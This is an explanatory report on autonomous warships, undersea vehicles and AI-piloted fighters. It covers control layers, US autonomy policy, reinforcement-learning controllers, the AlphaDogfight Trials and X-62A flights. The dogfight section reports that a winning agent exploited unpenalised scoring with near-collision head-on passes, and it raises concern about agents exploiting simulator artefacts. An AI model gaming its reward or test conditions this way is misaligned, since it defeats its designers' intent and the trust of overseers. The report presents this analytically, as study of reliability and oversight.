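# Autonomous warships, undersea vehicles and AI-piloted combat aircraft: what they have done and how far learned control can be trusted

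## What does the machine control, and which parts are learned?

An unmanned military vehicle is a boat, submarine or aircraft with nobody aboard to steer it. Navies call the boats unmanned surface vessels (USVs) and the submarines unmanned underwater vehicles (UUVs). Air forces have flown remotely piloted aircraft for decades and are now developing the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet built to fight alongside crewed fighters under a human's orders.

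In all of these vehicles, software does some of the crew's work, but how much varies enormously, and the word "autonomous" is a poor guide to the amount. In February 2026 the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* described the test flights of two CCA prototypes as "semi-autonomous". A month later Bradley (2026), writing for the software supplier Shield AI in *Beyond the Airframe*, said that the company's program had shown "full mission autonomy" on one of those prototypes. It is more useful to go through the crew's jobs one at a time and ask who or what does each.

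### The layers

The first job is sensing, in which software turns raw readings from cameras, radar, sonar, satellite-navigation receivers and inertial sensors into estimates of where the vehicle is, how fast it is turning and what lies around it. Learned software is best suited to this job, because a network trained on labelled pictures can usually detect a ship in a video frame better than hand-written rules can.

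The autopilot is the fast inner loop, which moves the rudder, fins or control surfaces and the throttle many times a second to hold a commanded heading, depth or turn. On aircraft, its rules are called flight-control laws, and engineers have written them by hand for generations. Above the autopilot is the slower navigation layer, which combines headings and speeds into a route and keeps the vehicle away from rocks and traffic. Mission autonomy is slower still and chooses routes, manoeuvres and tactics to carry out an order such as "search this area". Many products cover both navigation and mission autonomy, and the boundary between them is vague. The last layer is weapon release, which designers keep separate because law and policy treat it separately.

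The US Air Force's CCA programme uses a government-owned interface standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, to divide the software in two. According to the Department of the Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft's manufacturer supplies "flight autonomy" for the primary flight functions, and a separate company supplies mission autonomy for tactical and mission-level functions. Suppliers can then change the tactics without having to show again that the aircraft flies safely. This separation has been demonstrated in flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* reports that one of the prototypes, Anduril's YFQ-44A, flew under Shield AI's Hivemind software and then switched to Anduril's own without landing. Shield AI (2025) also describes a monitor between Hivemind and the flight controls that intervenes when a collision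 with the ground or another aircraft is imminent.

Experimental fighters follow the same plan. The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force uses to test new control software. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a neural network in the pilot's role in a simulation of that aircraft. The network issued a throttle setting, a roll rate and a load factor (how many g to pull), and the aircraft's own control system tracked those commands, so the network did not move any control surface directly. In X-62A flights in September 2024, described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a human pilot took that role and commanded pitch rate and roll rate.

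### Remote control, automation, autonomy

Under remote control, a person steers the vehicle over a data link. An automated machine follows a rule or route that someone set beforehand, such as holding a heading or visiting six points. An autonomous machine chooses among courses of action as the situation changes, within its orders. There is no sharp line between automation and autonomy, and a boat that follows waypoints but also avoids traffic has some of each. One vehicle can also combine all three, with an autopilot, autonomous navigation and a person who fires its weapons remotely.

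The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), classifies them by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous one engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous one whose operator can stop an engagement. How a platform is steered does not affect its classification, and the directive does not cover unarmed platforms. So an unarmed ship that crosses an ocean by itself is not an autonomous weapon, and a jet that flies itself but fires only at targets a person has selected is semi-autonomous.

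Outside the Pentagon, people describe human control of a weapon in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, nothing fires until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the machine goes ahead unless a person stops it, and with a human out of the loop, no one is in a position to stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones, and warns that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. One of its examples is Anduril's Altius drone, which the company has marketed as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on each engagement, which puts the human in the loop. The label depends on how a force uses the machine as well as on what the machine can do.

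US policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though many people assume it does. Targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

### A boat in a crosswind

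To see what "learned" means, suppose a boat must hold a heading while a steady wind pushes its bow to one side.

The traditional answer is a feedback law that somebody writes down. *Robust Path Following on Rivers Using Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses one for a model tanker, as a benchmark for a learned controller:

rudder angle = *K*p × course error + *K*d × turn rate + *K*i × accumulated course error

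Engineers call this a PID controller, for proportional, integral and derivative. The proportional term pushes back against the error, the derivative term damps the swing, and the integral term grows for as long as an error persists. The integral term matters in a steady wind because holding the bow against a constant push takes a constant rudder angle. If its gain, *K*i, is zero, only a standing error can produce that angle. The automatic tuning in that paper settled on a proportional gain of 2.81, a derivative gain of 64 and an integral gain of 0. If the wind calls for 5 degrees of opposing rudder, one can calculate by hand before launch that the boat will settle about 1.8 degrees off course (5 divided by 2.81).

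For a learned controller, the designer instead writes a score for good behaviour and uses training to find the rule. *Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller, built at ETH Zurich, that follows a path. Its heading part fits the example well.

Ten times a second, the controller receives its observations: the heading error, the turn rate, the boat's speeds, the next stretch of the route and its own last command. It then outputs an action: three numbers between −1 and 1 for the forward push, the sideways push and the twist. The twist is the one that matters for holding a heading. The function that maps observations to actions is called the policy, and here it is a neural network. A conventional routine then divides the forces among the thrusters, so even on this boat the lowest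 layer of control is hand-written.

After each step the simulator pays out a reward. For heading it is

*R* = 3 / (1 + 3*e*²)

where *e* is the heading error. A perfect heading earns 3 points. An error of one radian, about 57 degrees, earns 0.75 if the error is in radians. Jiang and colleagues also deduct points for large or jerky commands, since otherwise a policy could score well by throwing the controls from side to side.

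Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on such a score. The algorithm runs the policy in the simulator, checks which actions led to more reward than expected, and adjusts the network's weights to make those actions more likely. The goal is to increase the discounted sum of future rewards, Σ γ*ᵗ* *R*ₜ, with γ = 0.96. At ten steps a second, a point earned one second from now counts for about two thirds of a point earned now, and one earned five seconds from now for about an eighth. This horizon is suitable for steering but far too short for planning a patrol.

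All the training happened in simulation. Jiang and colleagues ran 1,024 simulated boats in parallel for 60 million steps, equivalent to about 69 days of sailing, in around 30 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The simulation added random wind and wave forces of up to a tenth of the boat's own thrust, currents of up to 0.2 metres a second and control delays of up to 0.2 seconds. It also varied the boats' mass and drag. A real boat has no sensor for its own drag, so the policy first trained with a summary of the true values, and a second network then learned to estimate that summary from the boat's recent movements and commands.

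The team ran the learned controller on two real boats, of 22 and 5 kilograms, without retraining it. They compared it with a model predictive controller, which uses hand-written equations of the boat's motion to work out the best commands a few steps ahead, and which they had tuned for each hull. On the heavier boat, the average heading error was 2.5 degrees for the learned controller and 1.9 for the predictive one. On the lighter boat, it was 2.0 degrees for the learned controller and 2.9 for the predictive one. The spread of the errors was about as large as the errors themselves, so it is hard to say which controller was better. In a simulation without wind or delay, the predictive controller was far more accurate, with an error of 0.07 degrees against 1.81, because its equations matched the simulated motion exactly.

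Other groups report a clearer advantage for learned control. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Tracking Control of an Autonomous Surface Vessel*, found that their learned controller had 35.51% lower tracking error than a model predictive controller in natural waters. *2-Level Reinforcement Learning for Ships on Inland Waterways* (2023) reports that, in simulated wind, waves and current, a PID controller swung from side to side while the learned one kept closer to the path. These comparisons depend heavily on how well the conventional controller was tuned, and in each study the people who tuned it were also presenting a learned controller. They still show that learned steering can work on the water and is at least competitive.

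The feedback law has only three gains, and an engineer can use them to calculate on paper how far the boat will sit from its heading in a given wind. Nobody can do that with the ETH policy network, which has roughly 35,000 weights, going by its published layer sizes. Engineers have to test the network or prove something about it mathematically, and neither is easy outside the conditions of training. Jiang and colleagues note that their model covers only low speeds and leaves out planing, when a hull skims over the water, which is how a fast attack boat travels.

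A controller can also behave differently in the physical world than in its simulator, a difference called the sim-to-real gap. A policy that the ETH team trained for one specific hull averaged about 1 degree of heading error in calm simulation and 4 degrees on the heavier real boat. Real disturbances explain some of the increase, but the team attributes the policy's weak performance to the sim-to-real gap. Differences in humidity and wind also make the move from simulation to real flight "very difficult" for aircraft, a former F-16 pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine.

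### Autonomous does not mean learned

The ETH boat has learned control but no mission autonomy, since a person drew the rectangle it follows. Mission autonomy without learned control is common. Just Security's history goes back to the Israeli Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could detect, attack and destroy radar emitters, and that arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Homing on a radio signal doesn't require a neural network. Other machines fall in between, and their only learned part is likely to be the image recognition. The quadcopters that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 used onboard computer vision to identify targets, while operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Such a drone can recognise a bomber with a trained network and fly towards it on an ordinary autopilot.

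For CCAs, the public record does not show which parts are learned. Janes reports that Shield AI bought Heron Systems, a firm that had applied reinforcement learning to jet aircraft. This makes learned tactics in Shield AI's Hivemind software plausible, but the purchase does not show that Hivemind uses them. The human's role is a little clearer. In *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*, Taylor reports General Atomics' statement that a person on the ground sent mission-level commands to its YFQ-42A, the other prototype, during a flight of more than four hours. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, states in *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) that AI algorithms controlled the X-62A against a crewed F-16 in 2023. Strauss (2024) reports in *Up to Speed* that safety pilots aboard the X-62A can disengage the AI,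 and that officials promise human oversight whenever weapons are involved.

The table compares five kinds of system. The entries for boats and undersea vehicles describe the usual arrangement for each class, and individual designs differ from it.

| System | Sensing | Autopilot | Navigation | Mission decisions | Weapon release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted attack boat | Cameras, with a person watching the picture | Conventional, where fitted | Remote pilot | Remote pilot | Remote pilot |
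| Medium USV | Radar and cameras; learned share often not public | Conventional | Software follows waypoints and avoids traffic | People on ship or shore set the task | People, if armed |
| Extra-large UUV | Sonar and inertial sensors; learned share not public | Conventional | Software, on a route planned before launch | Largely fixed before launch; details not public | Not public |
| CCA | Not public | Aircraft maker's flight autonomy | Mission software, under an operator's commands | Human gives the order, mission software carries it out; learned share not public | Human oversight, officials say |
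| AI test fighter (X-62A) | Own motion from aircraft sensors | Aircraft's own control system | AI agent, with safety pilots aboard | AI agent, within a set exercise | Outside the published tests |

### Reliable, safe, effective

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs as specified, under stated conditions, for a stated time. A probability means little without all three. For the boat, a full statement might be a 99% chance of staying within 5 degrees of the ordered heading for 24 hours in winds of up to 10 metres a second.

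The chance of finishing a mission without a failure depends heavily on how long the mission lasts. If failures strike at random and at a constant rate, the chance of getting through *t* hours is e^(−*t*/*M*), where *M* is the average time between failures. A vessel that averages 1,000 hours between failures has a 97.6% chance of completing one day and just under a 50% chance of completing thirty. The formula works well for pumps and circuit boards but poorly for a controller, because particular situations trigger a controller's failures. A policy that mishandles a following sea, in which waves come from behind the vessel, may do so every time it meets one.

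Safety is freedom from unintended death, injury and damage, and effectiveness is whether the vehicle achieves its military purpose. The Department of Defense directive lists reliability and effectiveness separately among the things testers must assess. The distinction matters because a boat can hold its heading with perfect reliability and still run onto a rock that its specification did not cover. Another boat may shut down at the first doubtful radar return, which is safe in open water but useless. The directive states that minimising failure "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

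In a contested setting, an opponent jams, deceives, attacks or adapts. The directive lists jamming, spoofing (faked signals) and decoys among the causes of failure, so a vessel that strays because someone faked its satellite signal has failed even if every component worked as built. Reliability figures from peacetime trials are also less trustworthy there, because an enemy, unlike the wind, adapts to how the boat behaves. An enemy who discovers that one odd radar reflection makes the boat turn the wrong way will produce that reflection on every sortie, so a case that came up one time in a thousand during trials becomes the normal one.

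Jamming can also change who is in control. Once the link is lost, people can no longer steer a remotely piloted boat or supervise a weapon, so someone must decide beforehand whether the machine then stops, returns home or continues. Bradley, who works for the company that sells Hivemind, writes that it carries out its mission in places where the data link is lost, but he gives no test figures.

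## How does an AI agent learn to dogfight in a simulator?

A dogfight is air combat within visual range, in which each pilot tries to reach a firing position first. An agent can learn to dogfight by trial and error in a simulator, as the ETH boat learned to steer. The main difference is that the agent has to respond to an opponent who is trying to win, rather than to wind.

### State, actions and gun

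*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail one such agent, which Lockheed Martin entered in a DARPA contest of one-on-one fights between simulated F-16s. Fifty times per simulated second, the agent received its own position, velocity, acceleration, attitude, fuel and thrust, along with the opponent's position, velocity and attitude, with no sensor noise. Each time, it output four numbers, for aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle, the inputs a pilot gives with stick, pedals and throttle lever.

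Two angles show who has the advantage. The antenna train angle lies between the direction in which one's own aircraft is heading and the line to the opponent. Li, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, calculate it from the aircraft's velocity **v** and the line of sight **d**:

antenna train angle = arccos( **v** · **d** / (|**v**| |**d**|) )

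The aspect angle lies at the other end of that line, between the opponent's tail and the direction back to one's own aircraft. Suppose both jets are flying north, one 2,000 feet behind the other. For the jet behind, both angles are zero, which is the ideal position, since it can shoot and its opponent can't. If the leading jet reverses course, the antenna train angle is still zero but the aspect angle is now 180 degrees, and each pilot has a shot. (Pope and colleagues use the names "track angle" and "adverse angle".)

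Energy matters as well, because a pilot can trade height for speed and speed for height. Specific energy expresses both as a height:

*E* = *h* + *v*² / 2*g*

where *h* is altitude, *v* is speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 32.2 feet per second squared. A jet at 10,000 feet flying at 600 feet a second has 10,000 + 360,000/64.4, or about 15,600 feet. A jet at 5,000 feet flying at 900 feet a second has 5,000 + 810,000/64.4, or about 17,600 feet. The lower aircraft is therefore better off. If it climbed to 10,000 feet with thrust exactly cancelling drag, it would arrive at about 700 feet a second, still faster than its opponent. Hard turns use up energy because they raise drag, so a pilot who turns too tightly too early has less to work with later. None of the reward terms in the Lockheed paper mentions energy. The agent can observe its height and speed, and has to find out from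 the results of its fights what they are worth.

The simulated gun fired no bullets. An aircraft lost health whenever it was between 500 and 3,000 feet from its opponent and inside a cone, 2 degrees wide, extending from the opponent's nose. The damage per second was

*D* = (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

with *d* the distance in feet, so a shot from 500 feet did damage five times as fast as one from 2,500. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or it went below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

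### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials from September 2019 to August 2020 as a low-risk first step in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that later put AI dogfighting agents into real aircraft. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran the events and built the simulator around JSBSim, an open-source model of aircraft flight. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives APL's account. DARPA picked eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech.

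APL also wrote practice opponents. "Zombie" flew straight at a fixed speed, "BUD FSM" selected scripted responses based on the state of the fight, and "AlphaMav0" was trained by reinforcement learning. The teams fought APL's opponents in November 2019 and January 2020 and each other in May. The early agents repeatedly flew into the ground, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. Even in the last round, one of the four finalists crashed three times.

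The final took place online because of the pandemic, on 18–20 August 2020. After two days of matches against APL's agents and each other, the top four teams met in a knockout. Each match consisted of 20 fights, all from neutral starting positions. Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Aurora 17–2 and then Lockheed 16–4 to win the tournament.

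Heron's agent then fought a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, call sign "Banger", who flew with a virtual-reality headset and a joystick. APL had designed his display to show the same information the agent received. DIGIT reported that the agents could not learn during the contest, so Banger faced a fixed policy. He lost 5–0, mostly to quick kills at the merge, the moment when two approaching fighters meet. After four defeats he said that "the kind of standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working", according to Verdict. In the fifth fight he manoeuvred hard out of the plane of the attack and lasted longer before losing. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a Navy squadron commander who reviewed the fights counted 15 valid gun attacks by the agent and none by the pilot.

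Heron's win got the publicity, but Pope and colleagues report that the Lockheed agent also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0.

### Lockheed's runner-up: three specialists and a selector

The contest's own score was almost useless for training a new agent, which practically never gets its nose within a degree of another jet at gun range and so has no reward to learn from. Lockheed therefore used reward shaping, in which designers add points for steps towards the goal.

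The team trained three policies separately, each with its own reward. One of them, the control-zone policy, learned to get behind an opponent and stay there. Its main term for position was

*R* = (*θ* − 2) × *S*(*φ*) − *θ* + 1

where *θ* is the antenna train angle and *φ* the aspect angle, each divided by 180 degrees. *S* is a smooth switch that is close to 0 behind the opponent, one half beside it and close to 1 in front. For an agent with its nose exactly on the target, *R* comes to about 1 from behind, 0 from the side and −1 head-on.

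The two shooter policies had −*θ*^(4/9) in place of that term, which doesn't include *φ*, so perfect aim earns the maximum of 0 from any direction. The exponent increases the penalty for small aiming errors. Being 10 degrees off target loses about 0.28 points, compared with 0.06 under a proportional penalty. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. The aggressive shooter earned more for close shots, which do the most damage but can leave it open to a counter-attack. The conservative shooter earned the same at any distance in range, so it tended to hold a scoring position. All three policies also lost points for flying too low or letting the opponent aim at them.

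A fourth network, the policy selector, chose ten times a second which specialist would fly the aircraft. The team froze the specialists before training the selector, so that they would not change while it learned to choose among them. A specialist took up to a month to reach its best performance, and the selector took up to a week. This arrangement, in which one policy chooses among others, is called hierarchical reinforcement learning.

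The agent first fought easy scripted aircraft. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the team added harder opponents: earlier versions of the agent, single specialists and imitations of rival teams' agents. Besides self-play, the agent faced thirty opponents in all. The training program then favoured the opponents the agent still struggled against, but no single opponent could take up more than 11.7% of fights.

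To choose its entry, Lockheed played each version 100 times against each of three opponents. The version it submitted won 64 fights and lost 15 against the first version of the hierarchical agent, won 62 and lost 26 against the conservative shooter, and won 65 and lost 16 against the aggressive one. Over all 300 fights, it won 134 more than it lost, compared with 52 more for the first version. However, the first version won 58 and lost 18 against itself, where the result should be roughly even, so the margins against that opponent may be too high for every version.

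### The head-on attack and the question of fairness

Heron's agent won largely by a tactic that pilots do not practise. It turned straight towards its opponent, fired as the two closed and broke away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. US training rules normally keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart and forbid gun attacks from the front, because two jets pointing at each other may collide. Keeping a distance also matters in combat, because an aircraft that destroys another at very close range may fly into the debris.

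The squadron commander says the shot is hard for a person because the target in a head-on merge is in range for only about three seconds, during which the pilot must judge range, lead and plane of motion while avoiding a crash. A contest agent issued 150 commands in that time. It also had no reason to hold back, because under the scoring that Pope and colleagues describe, an aircraft could lose only through gunfire or the altitude limit, and a near-collision carried no penalty. DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping can easily encourage behaviour its designers did not intend, but even without shaping, the contest's own score made the head-on pass worth the risk.

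It is fair to object that the contest favored the agent. It always knew exactly where its opponent was, and one of the event's hosts, who called its aim "superhuman", told Aviation Today (2020) that this never happens in real combat. There were no missiles. Banger felt no g-forces, which spared him some strain but also deprived him of the physical cues of flight, and GTRI noted that fighter pilots don't typically train in virtual reality. Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* reports that Heron's own representative conceded that the format put the pilot at a disadvantage.

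Colonel Dan Javorsek, the former F-16 pilot who ran the contest for DARPA and co-wrote the Lockheed paper, replied that the trials were about increasing trust in AI, whoever won. The programme's stated aims partly support him. They were to find out whether an algorithm could learn this kind of fighting at all, and whether an open contest would bring in new companies and speed up the work, neither of which required beating a human. The contest also seems to have worked as a way of finding suppliers. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* lists EpiSci, Lockheed Martin and Shield AI, which had bought Heron, among the companies on the programme that flew the X-62A.

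But DARPA and APL sometimes claimed more. DeMay and colleagues write that the trials showed AI agents could surpass human experts, and DARPA's acting deputy director said in his opening speech that the tools were ready for weapon designers to use. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the agents were very probably better than these pilots under these rules. Five fights is a small sample, and a pilot with a 45% chance of winning each independent fight would still lose all five about one time in twenty. However, the 15–0 count of gun attacks and Lockheed's separate sweep make luck an unlikely explanation.

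The reply about trust is also weaker on how agents are selected. The agents that win a contest with perfect data and head-on passes will be those that best exploit these conditions, and they may not be the best for a real aircraft. Javorsek himself raised a similar worry. "Modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed," he said in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), adding that the winner might have exploited some digital artefact that nobody had considered.

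### Self-play and its blind spots

A scripted opponent stops being useful once an agent can beat it every time. In self-play, the agent fights copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. APL's training system, the Coliseum, kept a library of past agents that were no longer being trained. The agent in training fought opponents from this library, mostly those near the top of the skill ranking. When it reached a set win ratio, the system stored a copy and began training the next version. Including old versions helps because an agent that fights only its latest self can lose the ability to beat earlier styles of fighting.

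The library is limited to tactics the agents have already used. If no version ever breaks off, dives to the altitude limit and comes back from below, the policy will still respond to that manoeuvre, but training will never have corrected the response, which could be terrible. Li and colleagues point out more generally that training against fixed opponents or through simple self-play causes a policy to overfit, so that it does well against familiar opponents and poorly against unfamiliar ones. Their own pool of opponents starts with a rule-based expert and adds new policies as they become good enough against it.

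Skill rankings can hide an agent's weakness against particular opponents. The Coliseum used Elo ratings, the chess system, which give each player a single number. If A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three can have the same rating although each regularly loses to one of the others. Lockheed's specialists showed a mild version of this pattern. The conservative shooter did better against aggressive opponents than against defensive ones, and the aggressive shooter did slightly better against defensive ones, so neither was simply stronger. An enemy can train an opponent specifically to find such a weakness.

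### More aircraft and longer ranges

Research since the Trials has moved towards team fights and missiles. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, still used guns, but with up to ten aircraft on each side, a mix of F-16s and slower A-4s. A learned commander policy chose among specialist policies for attacking, taking up position and defending, as in Lockheed's system. In 1,000 fights at each team size, the system won 90% with three aircraft a side, 87% with five and 83% with ten. Its training gave a larger reward for kills made from behind, the classical position.

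Those figures are less impressive than they look. The opponents had no commander and picked at random among the same team's trained specialists (70% attack, 20% positioning, 10% defence). A single network without the hierarchy never won, but it faced strong opponents from the start, with no easier stages, so the comparison does not show how much the hierarchy contributed. The gun also made kills easy. It reached 3.5 kilometres, nearly four times as far as in the Trials, and had an 80% chance of a kill in each simulation step of a hundredth of a second, so few aircraft would survive even brief exposure to it.

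Beyond visual range, the agent has to decide when a radar track is good enough to fire on, how to use its few missiles and when to turn away from an incoming one. Steering matters less, and most of these systems leave it to an autopilot. *DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave each of two cooperating aircraft 12 commands to choose from, such as "turn left by 30° toward target", "dive" or "launch missile". A high-level policy assigned the roles of leader and supporter and held them for a set period, so the aircraft did not keep swapping them. The reported win rate of 87% is the peak of a training curve, not an average over new fights.

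Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, tested what happens to a policy when the aircraft changes. Their policy chose changes of heading, height and speed and when to fire, while the simulator picked the target and the weapon. They trained it only on the F-16, in one-on-one missile fights against a fixed rule-based opponent. Then, without further training, they had it fly five types of aircraft for 960 fights each, first with an autopilot tuned to each type and then with the F-16's autopilot in every aircraft.

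| Aircraft | Win rate with its own autopilot | Win rate with the F-16's autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 (used in training) | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% |

Both columns in the F-16 row describe the same set-up, so the 0.3-point difference between them gives an idea of how much the results vary by chance. On the four unfamiliar aircraft, the policy averaged 45.5% with matching autopilots and 13.2% without. Its tactics carried over to new aircraft only when a conventional, hand-tuned autopilot made each one respond the same way to a command such as "turn 30 degrees". A policy trained on all five types averaged 55% across them, compared with 47% for the F-16 policy.

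### How far a win rate carries over

A win rate depends on the opponent, aircraft, autopilot and rules as well as the policy. Sun and Tan's F-22 went from winning 80% of its fights to winning none when only the autopilot changed. Running more fights under the same conditions doesn't solve this problem. With 960 fights, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way, but all 960 were against the same fixed opponent, and the win rate against a different one could be far outside that range.

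Lockheed tested its entry for the Trials against three opponents chosen because they resembled rivals' earlier agents, and it won 64% of those fights. Against the real Heron agent, it won 4 of 20. The starting positions differed, since some in the tests favoured one side, but a drop that large suggests that the test opponents were poor substitutes for Heron's agent.

Scripted opponents are still useful for checking whether an agent has learned the basics and for comparing two versions under identical conditions. But a high score against a script is weak evidence of how the agent would do against a human pilot, who can watch it fight and change tactics, as Banger tried to do within five rounds.

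Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about a millionth on different graphics processors. At fifty commands a second, these differences sometimes built up enough to turn a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by cutting off the extra decimal places, but real sensors have much larger errors. Sun and Tan's simulator, one of the more thorough open ones, has incomplete models of electronic warfare, communications, weather and countermeasures. The Lockheed team proposed next adding imperfect information and other types of aircraft to its simulator, before moving to small drones and then full-size jets.

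## What happened when AI agents flew real fighter aircraft?

DARPA had planned to fly its dogfighting agents on small aircraft before putting them in a full-size jet. Instead, in December 2022, the agents went straight from the simulator to the X-62A, the Air Force's modified two-seat F-16. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), this saved a year or more.

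The X-62A made the shortcut possible because its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, engineers can swap one agent for another in minutes, and a safety pilot can switch the agent off. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which had run the AlphaDogfight Trials, wrote the software that connects each agent to the jet. APL reports that its team also programmed in the training rules and built the simulated weapons, so "kills" were calculated, as they had been in the Trials.

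### December 2022: simulated opponents

The first series had 12 flights between 1 and 16 December. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, agents from two programmes took turns flying the aircraft. DARPA's ACE agents, from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL, flew dogfights. Agents from the laboratory's own programme, Autonomous Air Combat Operations, flew one-on-one engagements beyond visual range. All the opponents were simulated. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports that the AI flew for more than 17 hours.

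A simulated opponent is a sensible place to start because nobody can collide with it and the software has its exact position. If the fight goes differently than it did in the simulator, the likely causes are the real aircraft, the delays in its systems and the air around it. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he did not specify.

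### September 2023: a crewed F-16

The X-62A made more flights in April 2023, then spent two weeks that September fighting a human-piloted F-16. Defense News reports that the AI started some of the scenarios at a disadvantage.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents' simulator had no rule against overloading the airframe, and that the programme added one before live flying began. Near-collisions like those of Heron's agent in the AlphaDogfight Trials were also forbidden. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* lists conditions for calling off a fight, including dropping below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. Before an agent could fly, the company required it to win more than 90% of the fights it began on the offensive and be destroyed in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive.

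The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which, officials say, the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The 1,200 figure is almost certainly their closing speed, which is how the Test Pilot School's commandant, Colonel James Valpiani, used it in The War Zone's *Next big challenge for AI dogfighting is keeping track of enemies up close*. At that speed, the two jets would close a 2,000-foot gap in a little over a second. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the jet's speed as Mach 2, which looks like a misreading.

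The 412th Test Wing at Edwards Air Force Base, where the X-62A flies, counts 21 test flights in all, with more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. With an average of nearly 5,000 lines changed per flight, the flights tested a series of different controllers, which limits what their results can show about reliability. Defense News also includes the dogfights in the 21, while Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 before them. The announcements don't give the number of engagements against the crewed F-16.

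Two pilots sat in the X-62A, watching its systems and switching between agents. They never had to take over, and the 412th Test Wing reports that nobody used the safety switch during the dogfights. The claim that the AI followed the training rules comes from the programme itself. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* cites a DARPA video for the statement that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the AI kept to all the training rules. Shield AI makes a slightly weaker claim, describing "near-zero safety violations" as a priority. Outsiders can't check either version without a published log of the flights.

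Hefron and Valpiani withheld the win–loss record on national-security grounds, and Hefron said the flights were meant to show that such agents could be tested safely. Copp's Associated Press report, *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (2024), states that some versions of the AI in testing on the X-62A were already beating human pilots. It gives no score, and other versions may have lost.

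### What the opponent gave away

In the AlphaDogfight Trials the agents had perfect knowledge of the opponent, and they had most of that knowledge in real flight too. The X-62A had no sensors that could track a jet all the way round a close fight, so the team put pods on both aircraft. The crewed F-16 transmitted its own position and motion to the agent over a data link, which an enemy would not do. Hefron pointed out that these data were noisier than a simulator's.

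Close-range sensing is hard even with good equipment. According to The War Zone, a nose radar covers only a cone ahead of the aircraft, so an opponent can turn out of view. A human pilot keeps track of the opponent by looking over a shoulder. Cameras all around the jet would also keep it in sight, but a flat picture does not directly give distance or closing speed.

The arrangement has a scientific justification. Valpiani said the team wanted to isolate variables, and if an agent with poor sensor data loses a fight, engineers can't easily tell whether its tactics or its sensing was at fault. But it also means that the 2023 flights provide evidence about manoeuvring and safe control, and very little about finding and tracking an enemy.

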